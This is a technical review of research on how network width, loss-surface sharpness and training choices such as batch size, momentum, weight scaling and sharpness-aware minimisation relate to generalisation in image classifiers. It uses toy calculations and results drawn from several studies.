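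In one experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose to 2/0.01 = 200. The weights began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and after about 215 more steps the loss jumped. But training did not diverge, and the loss kept falling over the long run, with many small rises.

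In a similar experiment, Cohen and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training. The largest eigenvalue immediately started to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit, so the learning rate had been limiting the curvature. They do not know why progressive sharpening occurs, but it can be very strong. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that no limit applied, the largest eigenvalue rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Gradient descent would need a learning rate below about 0.0009 to stay stable at that peak.

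The formula 2/η does not depend on width. If a narrow and a wide network train with the same learning rate η and both reach the edge of stability, they have about the same largest eigenvalue, whatever their other differences.

Networks that don't reach the limit may differ, so Cohen and colleagues also measured sharpening with a numerical method that follows gradient flow, which has no such limit. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with five random starts at each width. The largest eigenvalue rose less in wider networks, and its peak during training was lower on average. They tried two weight scalings, and with the standard one they could not tell whether this trend continued from 512 to 1,024 units.

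These experiments do not support the premise of Bisla and colleagues for the steepest direction. In that direction, wider networks were either as sharp as narrow ones, because of the learning rate, or less sharp.

### Back to the 2,916 networks

This agrees with the width coefficient of −0.063 for the largest eigenvalue. The other settings affected it far more. The largest eigenvalue was higher with a larger batch in 99 per cent of pairs, lower with a higher learning rate in 85 per cent, and lower with more momentum in 95 per cent.

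The edge of stability correctly predicts the direction of the learning rate's effect, but not of momentum's. For the common form of momentum, Cohen and colleagues derive a limit of (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the momentum coefficient. Raising β from 0 to 0.9 should raise the limit from 2/η to 3.8/η, yet networks with more momentum almost always had lower eigenvalues. This limit therefore can't have determined the final curvature of those networks.

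Three differences between the experiments help to explain this. Bisla and colleagues used batches of 32 to 512 images, but the formula holds for training on the full data set. Cohen and colleagues found that with small batches the largest eigenvalue stays below 2/η, and that it is lower for smaller batches. Bisla and colleagues' networks were also close to the end of training. With cross-entropy loss, the largest eigenvalue usually drops at that stage, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes confident about its training images. Finally, Bisla and colleagues computed the Hessian after normalising the filters, which multiplies the curvature along a filter's weights by the square of the filter's original norm.

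The learning-rate limit therefore only partly explains the near-zero width coefficient. It does show that the steepest curvature depends heavily on the training procedure, and the coefficients for batch size and momentum also support this.

Training with small batches can also lead to a curvature that does not depend on width. Xu and colleagues analysed deep linear networks whose training labels contain noise. They assumed that training with small batches and a small learning rate finds, among the solutions with the lowest loss, the one where the gradient varies least between batches. According to their formula, the trace at this solution depends on the inputs, the target function, the label noise and the depth, but not on the width, as long as the width is at least the rank of the target. That rank can't exceed the number of outputs, so a width of ten would be enough for a task with ten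 classes, like CIFAR-10.

In this model, training reaches a sharper solution when the noise is unbalanced across outputs. With two outputs, two layers and equal noise on both outputs, training reaches the flattest possible solution, with a trace of 8. If one output has ten times as much noise as the other, the formula gives a trace of 18.7, although solutions with a trace of 8 still exist. Xu and colleagues found that unbalanced label noise also led to sharper solutions in ordinary multilayer networks, recurrent networks and transformers. But the result that width does not matter is a theorem about linear networks, so it is a weaker guide to a ResNet.

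### How the weights scale with width

The one-example network also shows how the starting weights affect curvature. Widening a network means choosing how large the new weights should be, whether to multiply the output by a constant, and whether to change the learning rate. The three common sets of choices each give a different relation between width and curvature. In the table, "about 1" means random values with a standard deviation of 1, and the curvature leaves out a part that vanishes once the network fits its example.

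| Scaling | Output of N units | Starting weights | Learning rate | Curvature at the start | Stability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Σ uⱼvⱼ | u about 1, v about 1/√N | η | N + 1 | 2/η |
| Neural-tangent | (1/√N) Σ uⱼvⱼ | all about 1 | η | 2 | 2/η |
| Maximal-update | (1/N) Σ uⱼvⱼ | all about 1 | ηN | 2/N | 2/(ηN) |

Standard scaling, the usual choice, keeps the output at a sensible size at the start of training, but the curvature grows in proportion to the width. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit on curvature for stable training is 200, so a network with more than about 200 units would start out unstable.

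Under neural-tangent scaling, each weight needs to move only a little to fit the data, and weights move less in wider networks. The curvature stays close to its starting value, so very wide networks show almost no progressive sharpening. They also learn almost no new features, because the hidden units respond to inputs much as they did before training.

Maximal-update scaling compensates with a higher learning rate, so the hidden units keep changing substantially at any width. Its main practical benefit is that a learning rate tuned on a small network also works on a large one.

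Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, compared the scalings in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With maximal-update scaling, the largest eigenvalue followed nearly the same curve at different widths for most of training, and rose to near the edge of stability. With neural-tangent scaling, the eigenvalue fell as width grew. With standard scaling, it started high and grew with width, and training diverged at large learning rates unless they were reached gradually from a low starting value.

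For maximal-update scaling, Noci and colleagues multiplied the Hessian by the width N before computing its eigenvalues, to match the learning rate, which also grows with N. If the sharpness they report is the same at every width, the largest eigenvalue of the unscaled Hessian is proportional to 1/N, so it halves when the width doubles.

They found the same agreement between widths in residual networks trained on ImageNet and in transformers trained on text. They proved part of this agreement for a two-layer linear network, where the equations that govern training do not contain the width N. Width affects only the starting point there, by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N. However, the training loss fell faster in wider networks, and the gap between the loss curves of different widths grew over time.

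The smaller eigenvalues also differed with width, settling at lower values in narrower networks. This resembles the invented example above, where the curvature outside the largest eigenvalues grows with width. But the trace, which sums all the eigenvalues, depended on width early in training and later approached the same level for every width. So these experiments only weakly support the idea that wider networks have more curvature in their smaller eigenvalues.

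Noci and colleagues also trained for longer, until the largest eigenvalue began to drop, which happened earlier in wider networks. After the same number of epochs, a wider network could therefore already have become flatter in its steepest direction while a narrower one had not. Bisla and colleagues instead stopped training at a fixed loss, which should reduce this effect, though networks of different widths may reach that loss at different points in the drop.

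The two findings on standard scaling are compatible because they describe different stages of training. A wide network starts with more curvature but gains less, so its peak can be lower than a narrow network's, as Cohen and colleagues found, or higher, depending on which effect is larger. The starting curvature keeps growing with width, which might be why the trend was unclear between 512 and 1,024 units.

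A comparison of standard and neural-tangent scaling also shows how much the noise-based measures depend on the units of the weights. At the start of training, the two versions of the one-example network compute the same functions with the same number of weights. The only difference is that neural-tangent scaling moves the factor 1/√N out of the output weights and into a constant. With noise of σ = 0.01, the quadratic formula gives these average rises in loss:

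| Scaling | 32 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00165 | 0.00325 |
| Neural-tangent | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

In one set of units the wider network is twice as sharp, and in the other the two are equally sharp.

Bisla and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they normalised their filters. They gave every filter a length of 1, which makes its weights smaller as the network widens. In the last group of layers, a typical weight is about 0.021 at width 32 and 0.015 at width 64, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at both widths. They could instead have divided each filter by its root-mean-square weight and moved that factor into the constant, so that a typical weight was 1 at every width. The networks would have computed the same functions, and the noise would have been 1 per cent of a typical weight at both widths. Some of the rise in the low-pass filter measure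 between widths 32 and 64 may therefore come from this choice of units and not from how the networks generalise.

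## Why wider networks generalise better

The claim that a large network in a sharp minimum can beat a small one in a flatter minimum also assumes that wider networks generalise better. This assumption is better supported than the one about sharpness. In the ResNet18 experiment, the wider network had the smaller generalisation gap in 84 per cent of pairs. Bisla and colleagues attribute this to capacity but don't explain how it reduces the gap. Other researchers have worked out more specific explanations, but they disagree about whether flatness plays any part.

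### Where width helps and where it does not

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) made 15 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training labels wrong, then trained ResNet18 networks of many widths, up to the standard width of 64, for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Test error followed the double-descent curve, peaking where the networks could only just fit the training set. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports the same pattern for transformers and plain convolutional networks, provided training uses neither regularisation nor early stopping (ending training before the network has fitted everything it can).

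To explain where the peak falls, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error. They conjecture that the peak occurs where this number is close to the number of training examples. Widening a network raises its effective complexity, and so does training it for longer, so a wide network's test error can rise to a peak and then fall during a single training run. Adding training data can even make a network worse, if it could easily fit the original data but can barely fit the larger set.

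Maddox and colleagues repeated the width experiment on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes. The training loss first came close to zero at a width of about 20, where a ResNet18 has 1.1 million parameters. Multiplying examples by outputs would put the threshold at 5 million parameters, or a width of about 43, which is too high for this network. With correct labels, the test loss showed double descent but the test error didn't. The test error peaked only when they corrupted 20 per cent of the labels.

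Later papers also conclude that the peak is not inevitable. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* attributes the peak to the relationship between the model and the task. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of early stopping and similar practices.

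Past the threshold, the benefit of width is more consistent. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained 11 widths of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without label noise or weight decay. Test error kept falling with width even after the networks were wide enough to fit every training image. They found the same for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 32,768 units. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 128 units were enough to reach zero training error, but much wider networks had lower test error.

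The premise therefore holds on CIFAR-10 with clean labels for widths of 32 to 64, which are well past the threshold. It can fail for networks near the threshold, especially with noisy labels. The size of the benefit also varies, and it was much smaller in the networks of Jiang and colleagues.

### What "capacity" could mean

Capacity is usually formalised as the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a network can label in every possible way. Neyshabur and colleagues noted in 2017 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly as its depth times its number of parameters. Classical guarantees get weaker as the VC dimension rises, so they predict a larger generalisation gap for wider networks. A higher VC dimension therefore cannot explain why the gap shrinks with width.

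However, a network that can fit more functions does not necessarily learn a more complex one. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures the complexity a network has learnt by its number of effective parameters, which reflects how heavily its predictions depend on individual training labels. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, this number rose steadily with network size when computed on the training images. When computed on test images, it fell with size once the networks had passed the interpolation threshold, so the larger networks behaved like simpler models on new images.

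If wide networks generalise better despite having sharper minima, the extra weights must make the learnt function simpler or more reliable in some way, so "capacity outweighs sharpness" is a misleading summary. Explanations differ over how the extra weights do this.

### The size of the weights

Neyshabur, Li and colleagues argue that capacity depends on how large the weights are and how far training moves them, and not on how many there are. They studied networks with one hidden layer of h ReLU units. Let U be the table of weights entering the hidden units, U₀ its random starting value, and V the table of weights leaving them. Up to constants and logarithms, they proved that

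test error ≤ margin error + √c ‖V‖ (‖U − U₀‖ ‖X‖ + ‖U₀X‖) / (γm) + √(h/m).

Here c is the number of classes, m the number of training examples, and X the table of all training inputs. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The margin error is a stricter training error that also penalises examples where the correct class scores less than γ above the next-highest class.

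Each hidden unit has a *unit capacity* β, the distance that training moved its incoming weights, and a *unit impact* α, the size of its outgoing weights. The main part of the bound comes from the sum of α × β over all h hidden units. If α and β both shrank as 1/√h, each product would shrink as 1/h and the sum would stay the same. In the trained networks, both shrank faster. If each fell as 1/h^0.6, for instance, the sum would fall as 1/h^0.2, so doubling the width would reduce it by 13 per cent.

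The total size of the incoming weights eventually rose with width because of the random starting values, but the distance between the trained weights and those starting values fell. A unit's trained weights were almost perpendicular to its starting weights in small networks and pointed in almost the same direction in large ones. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues suggest that a very wide layer already contains most of the features it needs by chance, so training doesn't have to change it as much.

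Their bound was the only one they compared that kept falling as networks grew to about 100 million parameters, but its values are far too large to guarantee anything about a particular network. Its last term also rises with width. With 50,000 examples, that term is 0.05 for 128 units and 0.81 for 32,768, before constants. They suspect that it is an artefact of the proof, and they prove another version that removes it for very wide networks but has a weaker main term.

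The result also may not extend to deeper networks. Jiang and colleagues found that multiplying a noise-based sharpness measure by the distance from the starting weights lowered its width score. The generalisation gap tended to fall with width, so multiplying by the distance should have raised the score if the distance had fallen too. The total distance therefore probably grew with width in those convolutional networks.

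Sharpness does not appear in this bound, and it can vary widely while the norm of the input weights times the norm of the output weights stays the same. In the one-example network from the discussion of curvature, with 1,000 copies of its unit, the uneven arrangement has a curvature of about 1,000 and the even one a curvature of 2. The product of the norms is 1 in both (√1,000 × 1/√1,000 in the uneven network and 1 × 1 in the even one).

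Bisla and colleagues' claim depends on cases like this, where a wide network is sharp but no more complex than a narrow one. The weight-size account predicts a smaller generalisation gap as width grows at fixed sharpness, provided that the units move less and have smaller output weights. If the sum of α × β also stays fixed, width should bring no further benefit.

### Less variation between training runs

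Two networks of the same width that start from different random weights learn slightly different functions. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) argue that wider networks generalise better because these differences shrink as width increases.

Call the trained network's output f, and let f̄ be its average over many random starts. Each network then equals f̄ plus a deviation δ that averages zero. For squared error, the cross terms cancel on average, which leaves

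average error of one network = error of f̄ + average of δ².

Classification works similarly. A deviation slightly shifts the boundary between two classes. If f̄ already puts the boundary near the best place, a small shift in either direction adds little error, and that error grows as the square of the shift.

In a very wide network, training follows the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that determines how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. The kernel is a sum over hidden units, so its random part shrinks as 1/√h, like the error in an average of h measurements. The deviation δ shrinks at the same rate. The extra error depends on δ², so it shrinks as 1/h, and doubling the width should halve it. The number of weights N in a deep network grows roughly as h², so Geiger and colleagues write the rates for δ and the extra error as N^(−1/4) and N^(−1/2).

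They tested the prediction on networks with five hidden layers, trained on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. The test error peaked at the threshold and then declined slowly. They fitted it with

test error = 0.054 + 6.4 N^(−1/2) − 49 N^(−3/4),

where the last term is a correction for finite size. This formula gives 6.4 per cent for 160,000 weights, 6.0 per cent for 640,000 and 5.7 per cent for 2.56 million. Each step doubles the width, and the part above 5.4 per cent falls from 0.99 to 0.58 to 0.32 points, which is close to halving. When they compared single networks with averaged ones and let the fit choose the exponent, it came out at −0.42 instead of −0.5.

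The most convincing evidence comes from ensembles. Averaging the outputs of many networks also reduces δ, so if width helps by reducing δ, averaging should remove most of width's advantage. Geiger and colleagues averaged 20 networks at each size, and the test error became nearly constant as size increased beyond the threshold.

The same test on CIFAR-10 used small convolutional networks, whose threshold was at 24 to 28 channels per layer. Single networks of 40 to 64 channels reached 67 to 72 per cent accuracy, and the best single networks, with more than 1,000 channels, reached about 77.5 per cent. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks of 40 to 64 channels gave 80.5 to 80.7 per cent. Twenty networks of 64 channels have roughly as many weights as one network of 290 channels, so the ensemble beat the widest networks with far fewer weights. The ensembles' higher accuracy also suggests that the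 average function f̄ gets slightly worse as width grows, possibly because narrower networks learn more new features during training.

Maddox and colleagues mention a related result by Wilson and Izmailov, who eliminated double descent by averaging predictions over many separate solutions. However, Geiger and colleagues' derivation is a scaling argument, not a proof, and it assumes that the kernel hardly changes during training, which is often untrue of practical networks.

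The derivation doesn't use curvature, so it predicts that the gap shrinks with width even when sharpness stays the same. Each doubling of width reduces the gap by less than the one before, which could be one reason that width mattered less in the already very wide networks of Jiang and colleagues. Averaging 20 trained networks in an ensemble also lowers the error without moving any of them to a flatter minimum, so sharpness could fail to reflect the benefit.

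### A bias towards simple functions

Another approach is to ask which functions a network is likely to compute before training. Suppose someone draws all the weights at random from the starting distribution and records the labels the network gives to a fixed set of images. The prior P(f) is the probability of getting a particular list of labels f. It equals the share of weight space that produces f, weighted by the starting distribution. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, proposed log P(f) as a replacement for flatness.

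The argument starts from the finding that ordinary training reaches a function about as often as its share of the weight space would suggest, among all functions that fit the training data. If training usually ends in functions that generalise well, these functions must have a large prior. Zhang and colleagues also use a guarantee from learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m training examples satisfies

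error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where δ is a chosen failure probability and not the deviation of the previous account. With 500 examples and δ = 0.01, a function with prior e⁻⁵⁰ has an error of at most 11 per cent. For a function with prior e⁻¹⁵⁰, the limit is 31 per cent. Both priors are minute, but priors vary over so many orders of magnitude that the difference matters.

The prior can be uneven even in a small network. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of 128 inputs. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 million random parameter settings for a network with two layers of 40 units. If every function were equally likely, almost no function would have come up twice. Instead, some came up often enough to estimate their priors, and the most likely were the trivial functions that give the same answer to every input. The prior also correlated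 well with flatness in this example, as one would expect if functions that occupy a large share of weight space tend to have broad valleys.

On real images, the prior tracked test accuracy closely, while sharpness tracked it much more loosely. To produce networks with perfect training accuracy but different test accuracy, Zhang and colleagues trained on a correctly labelled set plus a varying number of wrongly labelled images. They used a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, and both that network and ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on pictures of cars and cats. When they trained the small network with Adam or Entropy-SGD instead of plain gradient descent, the relationship between sharpness and test accuracy broke down, while the prior's relationship with test accuracy hardly changed. For ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened the relationship with sharpness less.

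One network reached zero training error at epoch 140. Its sharpness kept falling over the next several hundred epochs, although the function and its prior stayed the same. Rescaling the network's layers at epoch 639 increased the sharpness steeply, until further training brought it down again.

These experiments compare functions rather than widths. Zhang and colleagues estimated each function's prior from the infinite-width limit, in which the outputs of a randomly initialised network follow a computable Gaussian distribution. A narrow and a wide version of the same architecture therefore get the same prior if they assign the same labels. In this account, width has no effect of its own at fixed sharpness, and widening a network would help only if training then ended in functions with larger priors, which the experiments did not test. Sharpness, in this view, matters only as an imperfect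 local sign of how much weight space a function occupies.

Wilson makes a related argument about model size in terms of soft inductive biases. A large model can represent more functions than a small one, but it can still be biased towards simple ones among those that fit the data. In his version of the guarantee, the length of the shortest description of the trained model replaces ln(1/P(f)), and this length is at most the size of the compressed file. A network with millions of extra weights can therefore have a strong guarantee if it compresses well. This explains why extra width need not do harm, but showing why it should help takes a further argument.

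### Fewer sharp directions

Maddox and colleagues use flatness to explain why wider networks generalise better. They measure complexity by effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves strongly. In a linear model with more weights than training examples, the weights can move in directions the data leave undetermined without changing any training prediction. Adding weights therefore adds more of these directions but does not necessarily increase complexity.

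They checked whether this also holds for neural networks. In a classifier with 2,181 parameters trained on a two-dimensional pattern, they moved the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, along the 500 flattest directions. None of the network's predicted labels changed. Moving the weights by 0.1 along the three sharpest directions changed the decision boundary substantially. In a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, they made increasingly large changes to the weights that avoided the sharpest directions, and more than 99 per cent of the predicted labels stayed the same for training and test images.

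For a linear model with a Gaussian prior on the weights, if the model is correct and the noise has variance 1, the average squared error is exactly 1 + N/n, where N is the effective dimensionality and n is the number of examples. With 200 examples, the error is 1.5 when N = 100 and 1.1 when N = 20. Maddox and colleagues also fitted linear models with a growing number of useless features. The test error followed a double-descent curve, which the effective dimensionality matched closely once the models could fit the data.

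In their explanation, a network at the interpolation threshold can fit its data only with precisely tuned weights, so it ends in a sharp minimum. As the network grows, flat solutions take up a rapidly increasing share of the volume of weight space, so training is more likely to find one. Wilson gives the same explanation of the second descent. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, also reports that on small image benchmarks, larger models beyond the threshold generalised better and had flatter minima.

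The main evidence comes from ResNet18 networks of varying width, trained on CIFAR-100. Maddox and colleagues kept the networks with a training loss below 0.1 and computed the Pearson correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap. They did the same for networks trained with 20 per cent of the labels corrupted.

| Measure | Correct labels | 20 per cent corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.86 |
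| Random noise, same size for every weight | −0.86 | 0.78 |
| Random noise, magnitude-aware | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of the path norm | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The path norm measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output and does not involve the loss. Its logarithm tracked generalisation about as well as effective dimensionality on correct labels and better on corrupted ones. The correlations therefore fit an explanation based on weight size as well as one based on flatness. Maddox and colleagues introduced the logarithm after the plain path norm did poorly, and they warn that its success is sensitive to details such as the sizes of the models compared.

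The low-pass filter measure ranked ResNet18 widths backwards on clean labels but did well in a double-descent test with 20 per cent label noise. The fixed-size noise measure of Maddox and colleagues (second row) changed sign in the same way. It jumps by a factor of thousands in networks near the threshold and rises gently with width beyond it. They report that the jump is still prominent with corrupted labels, which makes the gentle rise harder to see. With correct labels, the gentle rise dominates. This supports the idea that the low-pass filter measure's good result under label noise came mostly from networks close to the threshold.

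### Flatter and sharper at once

Maddox and colleagues say that wide networks generalise better because their minima are flatter, while Bisla and colleagues say that wide networks generalise better even though their minima are sharper. They disagree partly because they measure flatness differently. In the CIFAR-100 networks, effective dimensionality fell as width grew while the noise measure rose, so the same wide networks were flatter by the first measure and sharper by the second.

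Maddox and colleagues attribute the rise to the length of the noise vector, which grows with the number of weights when the noise on each weight stays the same size. Many weakly curved directions can then raise the loss under noise without increasing the number of strongly curved ones. The invented figures below use a curvature threshold of z = 1 and noise of σ = 0.01.

| | Narrow network | Wide network |
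|---|---|---|
| Directions of curvature 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Sum of all the other, tiny curvatures | 100 | 600 |
| Average rise in loss under noise | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| Effective dimensionality, 100 largest eigenvalues | 55 | 45 |
| Effective dimensionality, all eigenvalues | 155 | 645 |

The wide network is flatter when measured by its 100 largest eigenvalues but sharper when measured with noise. It is also sharper when measured by the full effective dimensionality, because each tiny eigenvalue λ adds λ/(λ + 1), which is almost λ, and millions of these contributions can add up to more than those of the large eigenvalues.

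Both Maddox and colleagues and Bisla and colleagues estimated effective dimensionality from about 100 eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue adds less than 1, so the estimate can't exceed about 100, however many weights the network has. Maddox and colleagues expect the missing eigenvalues to contribute negligibly. They checked this on small networks, for which they could compute every eigenvalue. The results give only limited support to the idea that width flattens minima, because once those networks could fit the training data, widening them further left test performance and effective dimensionality mostly unchanged.

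The estimates also gave very different results. Effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap in the CIFAR-100 networks, but a width coefficient of only 0.080 (95 per cent interval about 0.01 to 0.15) in the ResNet18 networks of Bisla and colleagues. One possible reason is the range of widths. The CIFAR-100 set included networks not far past the threshold, where the gap and the curvature both change a lot, and a Pearson correlation gives these extreme cases extra influence. The ResNet18 coefficient is a rank correlation between widths 32 and 64, so it does not give extreme cases that influence.

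Another possible reason is the stopping rule. Maddox and colleagues trained every network for 200 epochs, while Bisla and colleagues stopped each one at a loss of about 0.01. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found that wider networks need fewer epochs to reach a given loss, so after equal training a wider network will usually have the lower loss. With cross-entropy, a lower loss alone makes a network look flatter, because the curvature shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Some of the correlation of 0.94 may therefore come from how thoroughly each network had fitted its data. Zhang and colleagues tracked a network beyond zero training error, and it became flatter in this way without generalising any better.

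If flatness fully explains the benefit of width, width should help only by lowering the effective dimensionality, and two networks with the same effective dimensionality should have about the same gap whatever their widths. The ResNet18 results do not fit this well, because the wider network had the smaller gap in 84 per cent of pairs but the lower effective dimensionality in only 57 per cent. If the estimate of effective dimensionality is accurate, much of the benefit of going from 32 to 64 channels came from something else, such as smaller weights or less variation between runs. But the estimate leaves out almost all the eigenvalues, so it could have missed a real difference. Estimating the full sum with random vectors, for networks of different widths stopped at the same training loss, would show which explanation is right.

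## Whether sharpness still matters when width is held fixed

Bisla and colleagues' argument also depends on sharpness being harmful, so that of two networks with the same width, the one in the sharper minimum should have the larger generalisation gap. If that is false, extra width has no harm to outweigh, and wide networks generalise well in sharp minima just because of the usual benefit of width. Their low-pass filter measure scored 0.996 for batch size, which fits the premise, but batch size could affect the gap by another route. A stronger test would hold width fixed, change sharpness in several different ways, and check whether the gap changes with it each time.

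### Training that seeks flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes sharpness on purpose. Ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss at the current weights, while SAM lowers an estimate of the highest loss within a distance ρ of them. Searching for that highest point at every update would take too long, so SAM uses two steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights w and move a distance ρ uphill along it.
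2. Compute the gradient again at that point, go back to w, and take the ordinary downhill step with this new gradient.

The updated weights are therefore

w − η∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖),

where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

The two-weight ReLU network from the discussion of rescaling shows how SAM flattens a minimum. Its minima are the pairs with uv = 1, where the curvature is u² + v². Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so it can't move along the valley from u = 2, v = 0.5 (curvature 4.25) to the flattest point at u = v = 1 (curvature 2). SAM can, because its uphill step changes the smaller weight more than the larger one. Near the valley floor, the gradient computed after that step shrinks u² − v² by a fraction of about 2ηρ² per update. With a learning rate of η =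 0.01 and an uphill step of length ρ = 0.1, the difference halves roughly every 3,500 updates.

SAM also can't settle in minima as sharp as those where gradient descent can settle. *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) analyses a simplified version in which the uphill step is ρ times the unnormalised gradient. On a parabola of curvature a, that step moves a weight w to (1 + ρa)w, where the gradient is a(1 + ρa)w. Training then converges only if a(1 + ρa) is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, whereas plain gradient descent only needs a to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the highest stable curvature falls from 20 to 10.

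Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can improve accuracy considerably at a fixed width. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from ten sets of starting weights, with and without SAM. SAM raised average test accuracy from 72.0 to 79.4 per cent, and from 88.6 to 90.8 per cent when they also randomly rotated and cropped the training images. The networks in each comparison had the same width and starting weights, so capacity can't explain the difference. It is less clear whether flatness does, because SAM may change more than sharpness.

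### SAM's advantage grows with network size

Shin and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training on eight tasks, including image classification, sentiment analysis, predicting molecular properties and playing the video game Breakout. They trained networks of up to ten sizes per task, with three random seeds each, and tuned ρ separately. The smallest networks gained little from SAM, and on every task the gain tended to grow with the number of parameters. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they varied the width from 4 to 256 channels, which covers the widths of 32 to 64 that Bisla and colleagues studied.

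They suggest two reasons. One is that a larger network has more ways to fit the data, some flat and some sharp, so a method biased towards flat solutions can reach more of them. They fitted a curve in one dimension using networks with one hidden layer. With 5 or 10 hidden units, SAM and ordinary gradient descent found similar functions. With 100 or 1,000 units, the functions found by SAM were much simpler and varied less between random seeds. Starting from the same weights, the two methods ended in the same valley of the loss surface when the network was small and in different places when it was large.

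The other reason is that the best ρ rises with network size. For ResNet18 it was 0.01 in the smallest network and 0.2 in the three largest. A step of length ρ spread over n weights changes each weight by about ρ/√n, so ρ must grow as √n to keep the change per weight constant. Between 4 and 64 channels, the parameter count rises from about 45,000 to 11.2 million, so √n grows about 16-fold, close to the 20-fold rise in the best ρ. The best ρ does not follow √n in the largest networks. Between 64 and 256 channels, √n grows another fourfold, but the best ρ stayed at 0.2, even though 0.5 and 1 were also tested.

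This calculation also connects SAM to the dispute about measurement. The low-pass filter measure fixes the noise on each weight, so the total disturbance grows with width, whereas SAM with a fixed ρ keeps the total the same, so each weight's share shrinks. A wide network can therefore look fragile under the first convention and robust under the second.

Several further experiments narrow down when the gain grows:

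- **Wrong labels.** At the highest level of label noise, SAM's gain in accuracy rose from 5 per cent in small networks to nearly 50 per cent in large ones. Ordinary training overfitted more as the networks grew.
- **Sparse networks.** They removed connections from wide ResNet18 networks until about 701,000 weights remained, the same as in a narrow dense one. The average gain was 0.4 per cent in the dense network and about 0.8 per cent in the widest sparse one, so the parameter count alone does not determine it.
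- **Weak regularisation.** The gain stopped growing with size when they trained ResNet18 without weight decay, trained a language model without early stopping, or trained a vision transformer (an image classifier built on the transformer design) from scratch.
- **Little feature learning.** When they scaled the loss so that a VGG network behaved almost like a linear model, SAM did more than 10 per cent worse than ordinary training.

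Stronger weight decay did not let ordinary training match SAM at any size tested on ResNet18, so SAM does something that this simpler penalty does not.

Sharpness seems to matter by a different amount at different widths. This is important for the premise because the earlier decomposition of the gap treated the effects of width and sharpness as separate terms. If sharpness harms generalisation more in wide networks than in narrow ones, the benefit of width has to outweigh a harm that grows with width. But SAM could also help wide networks more because it reduces their sharpness further, with each unit of sharpness doing the same harm at every width. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

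### Batch size, optimisers and training loss

Changing the batch size also changes the sharpness at fixed width. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) reports the effect for two residual networks on CIFAR-10, with the generalisation gap computed from the cross-entropy loss.

| Network | Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 94 | 0.229 |
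| ResNet-20 | 8,192 | 613 | 0.399 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 128 | 9.3 | 0.180 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-4 | 8,192 | 19.0 | 0.306 |

In both networks, the larger batch gives a sharper minimum and a larger generalisation gap. A lower training loss makes a network look flatter, but this effect is small in the Wide-ResNet comparison because the training losses agreed to within about 12 per cent on average. That makes it the more convincing comparison.

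Flatter minima no longer generalised better when the optimiser changed instead of the batch size. On Wide-ResNets, Lion, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, reached the flattest minima. Their average largest eigenvalues were 0.6 to 1.7, compared with 9 to 103 for Adam and gradient descent with momentum. Yet Lion had the largest generalisation gap, 0.52 to 0.58, compared with 0.18 to 0.32 for the other two.

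Lion's very low training loss explains much of this. It ended between 0.000006 and 0.00035, compared with about 0.001 for gradient descent with momentum and 0.003 to 0.004 for Adam. A network that fits its training set this closely almost automatically has small Hessian eigenvalues. Its extreme confidence also raises the loss on each new image it misclassifies, which widens a gap computed from the loss. Lion's test error was no higher than Adam's. Without Lion, eight of the nine correlations between sharpness and the gap had the sign that the flat-minima idea predicts.

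Sharpness therefore fails across optimisers mainly because of one optimiser, and because the networks compared had fitted their data to very different degrees. But momentum caused a similar problem in ResNet-20 networks trained for only 50 epochs. Plain gradient descent gave the sharpest minima (eigenvalues of 960 to 1,097, against 158 to 202 with momentum) and the smallest generalisation gap, but the worst test error (11.5 per cent, against 9.1 to 9.2). So sharpness ranked these networks correctly by test error but not by gap.

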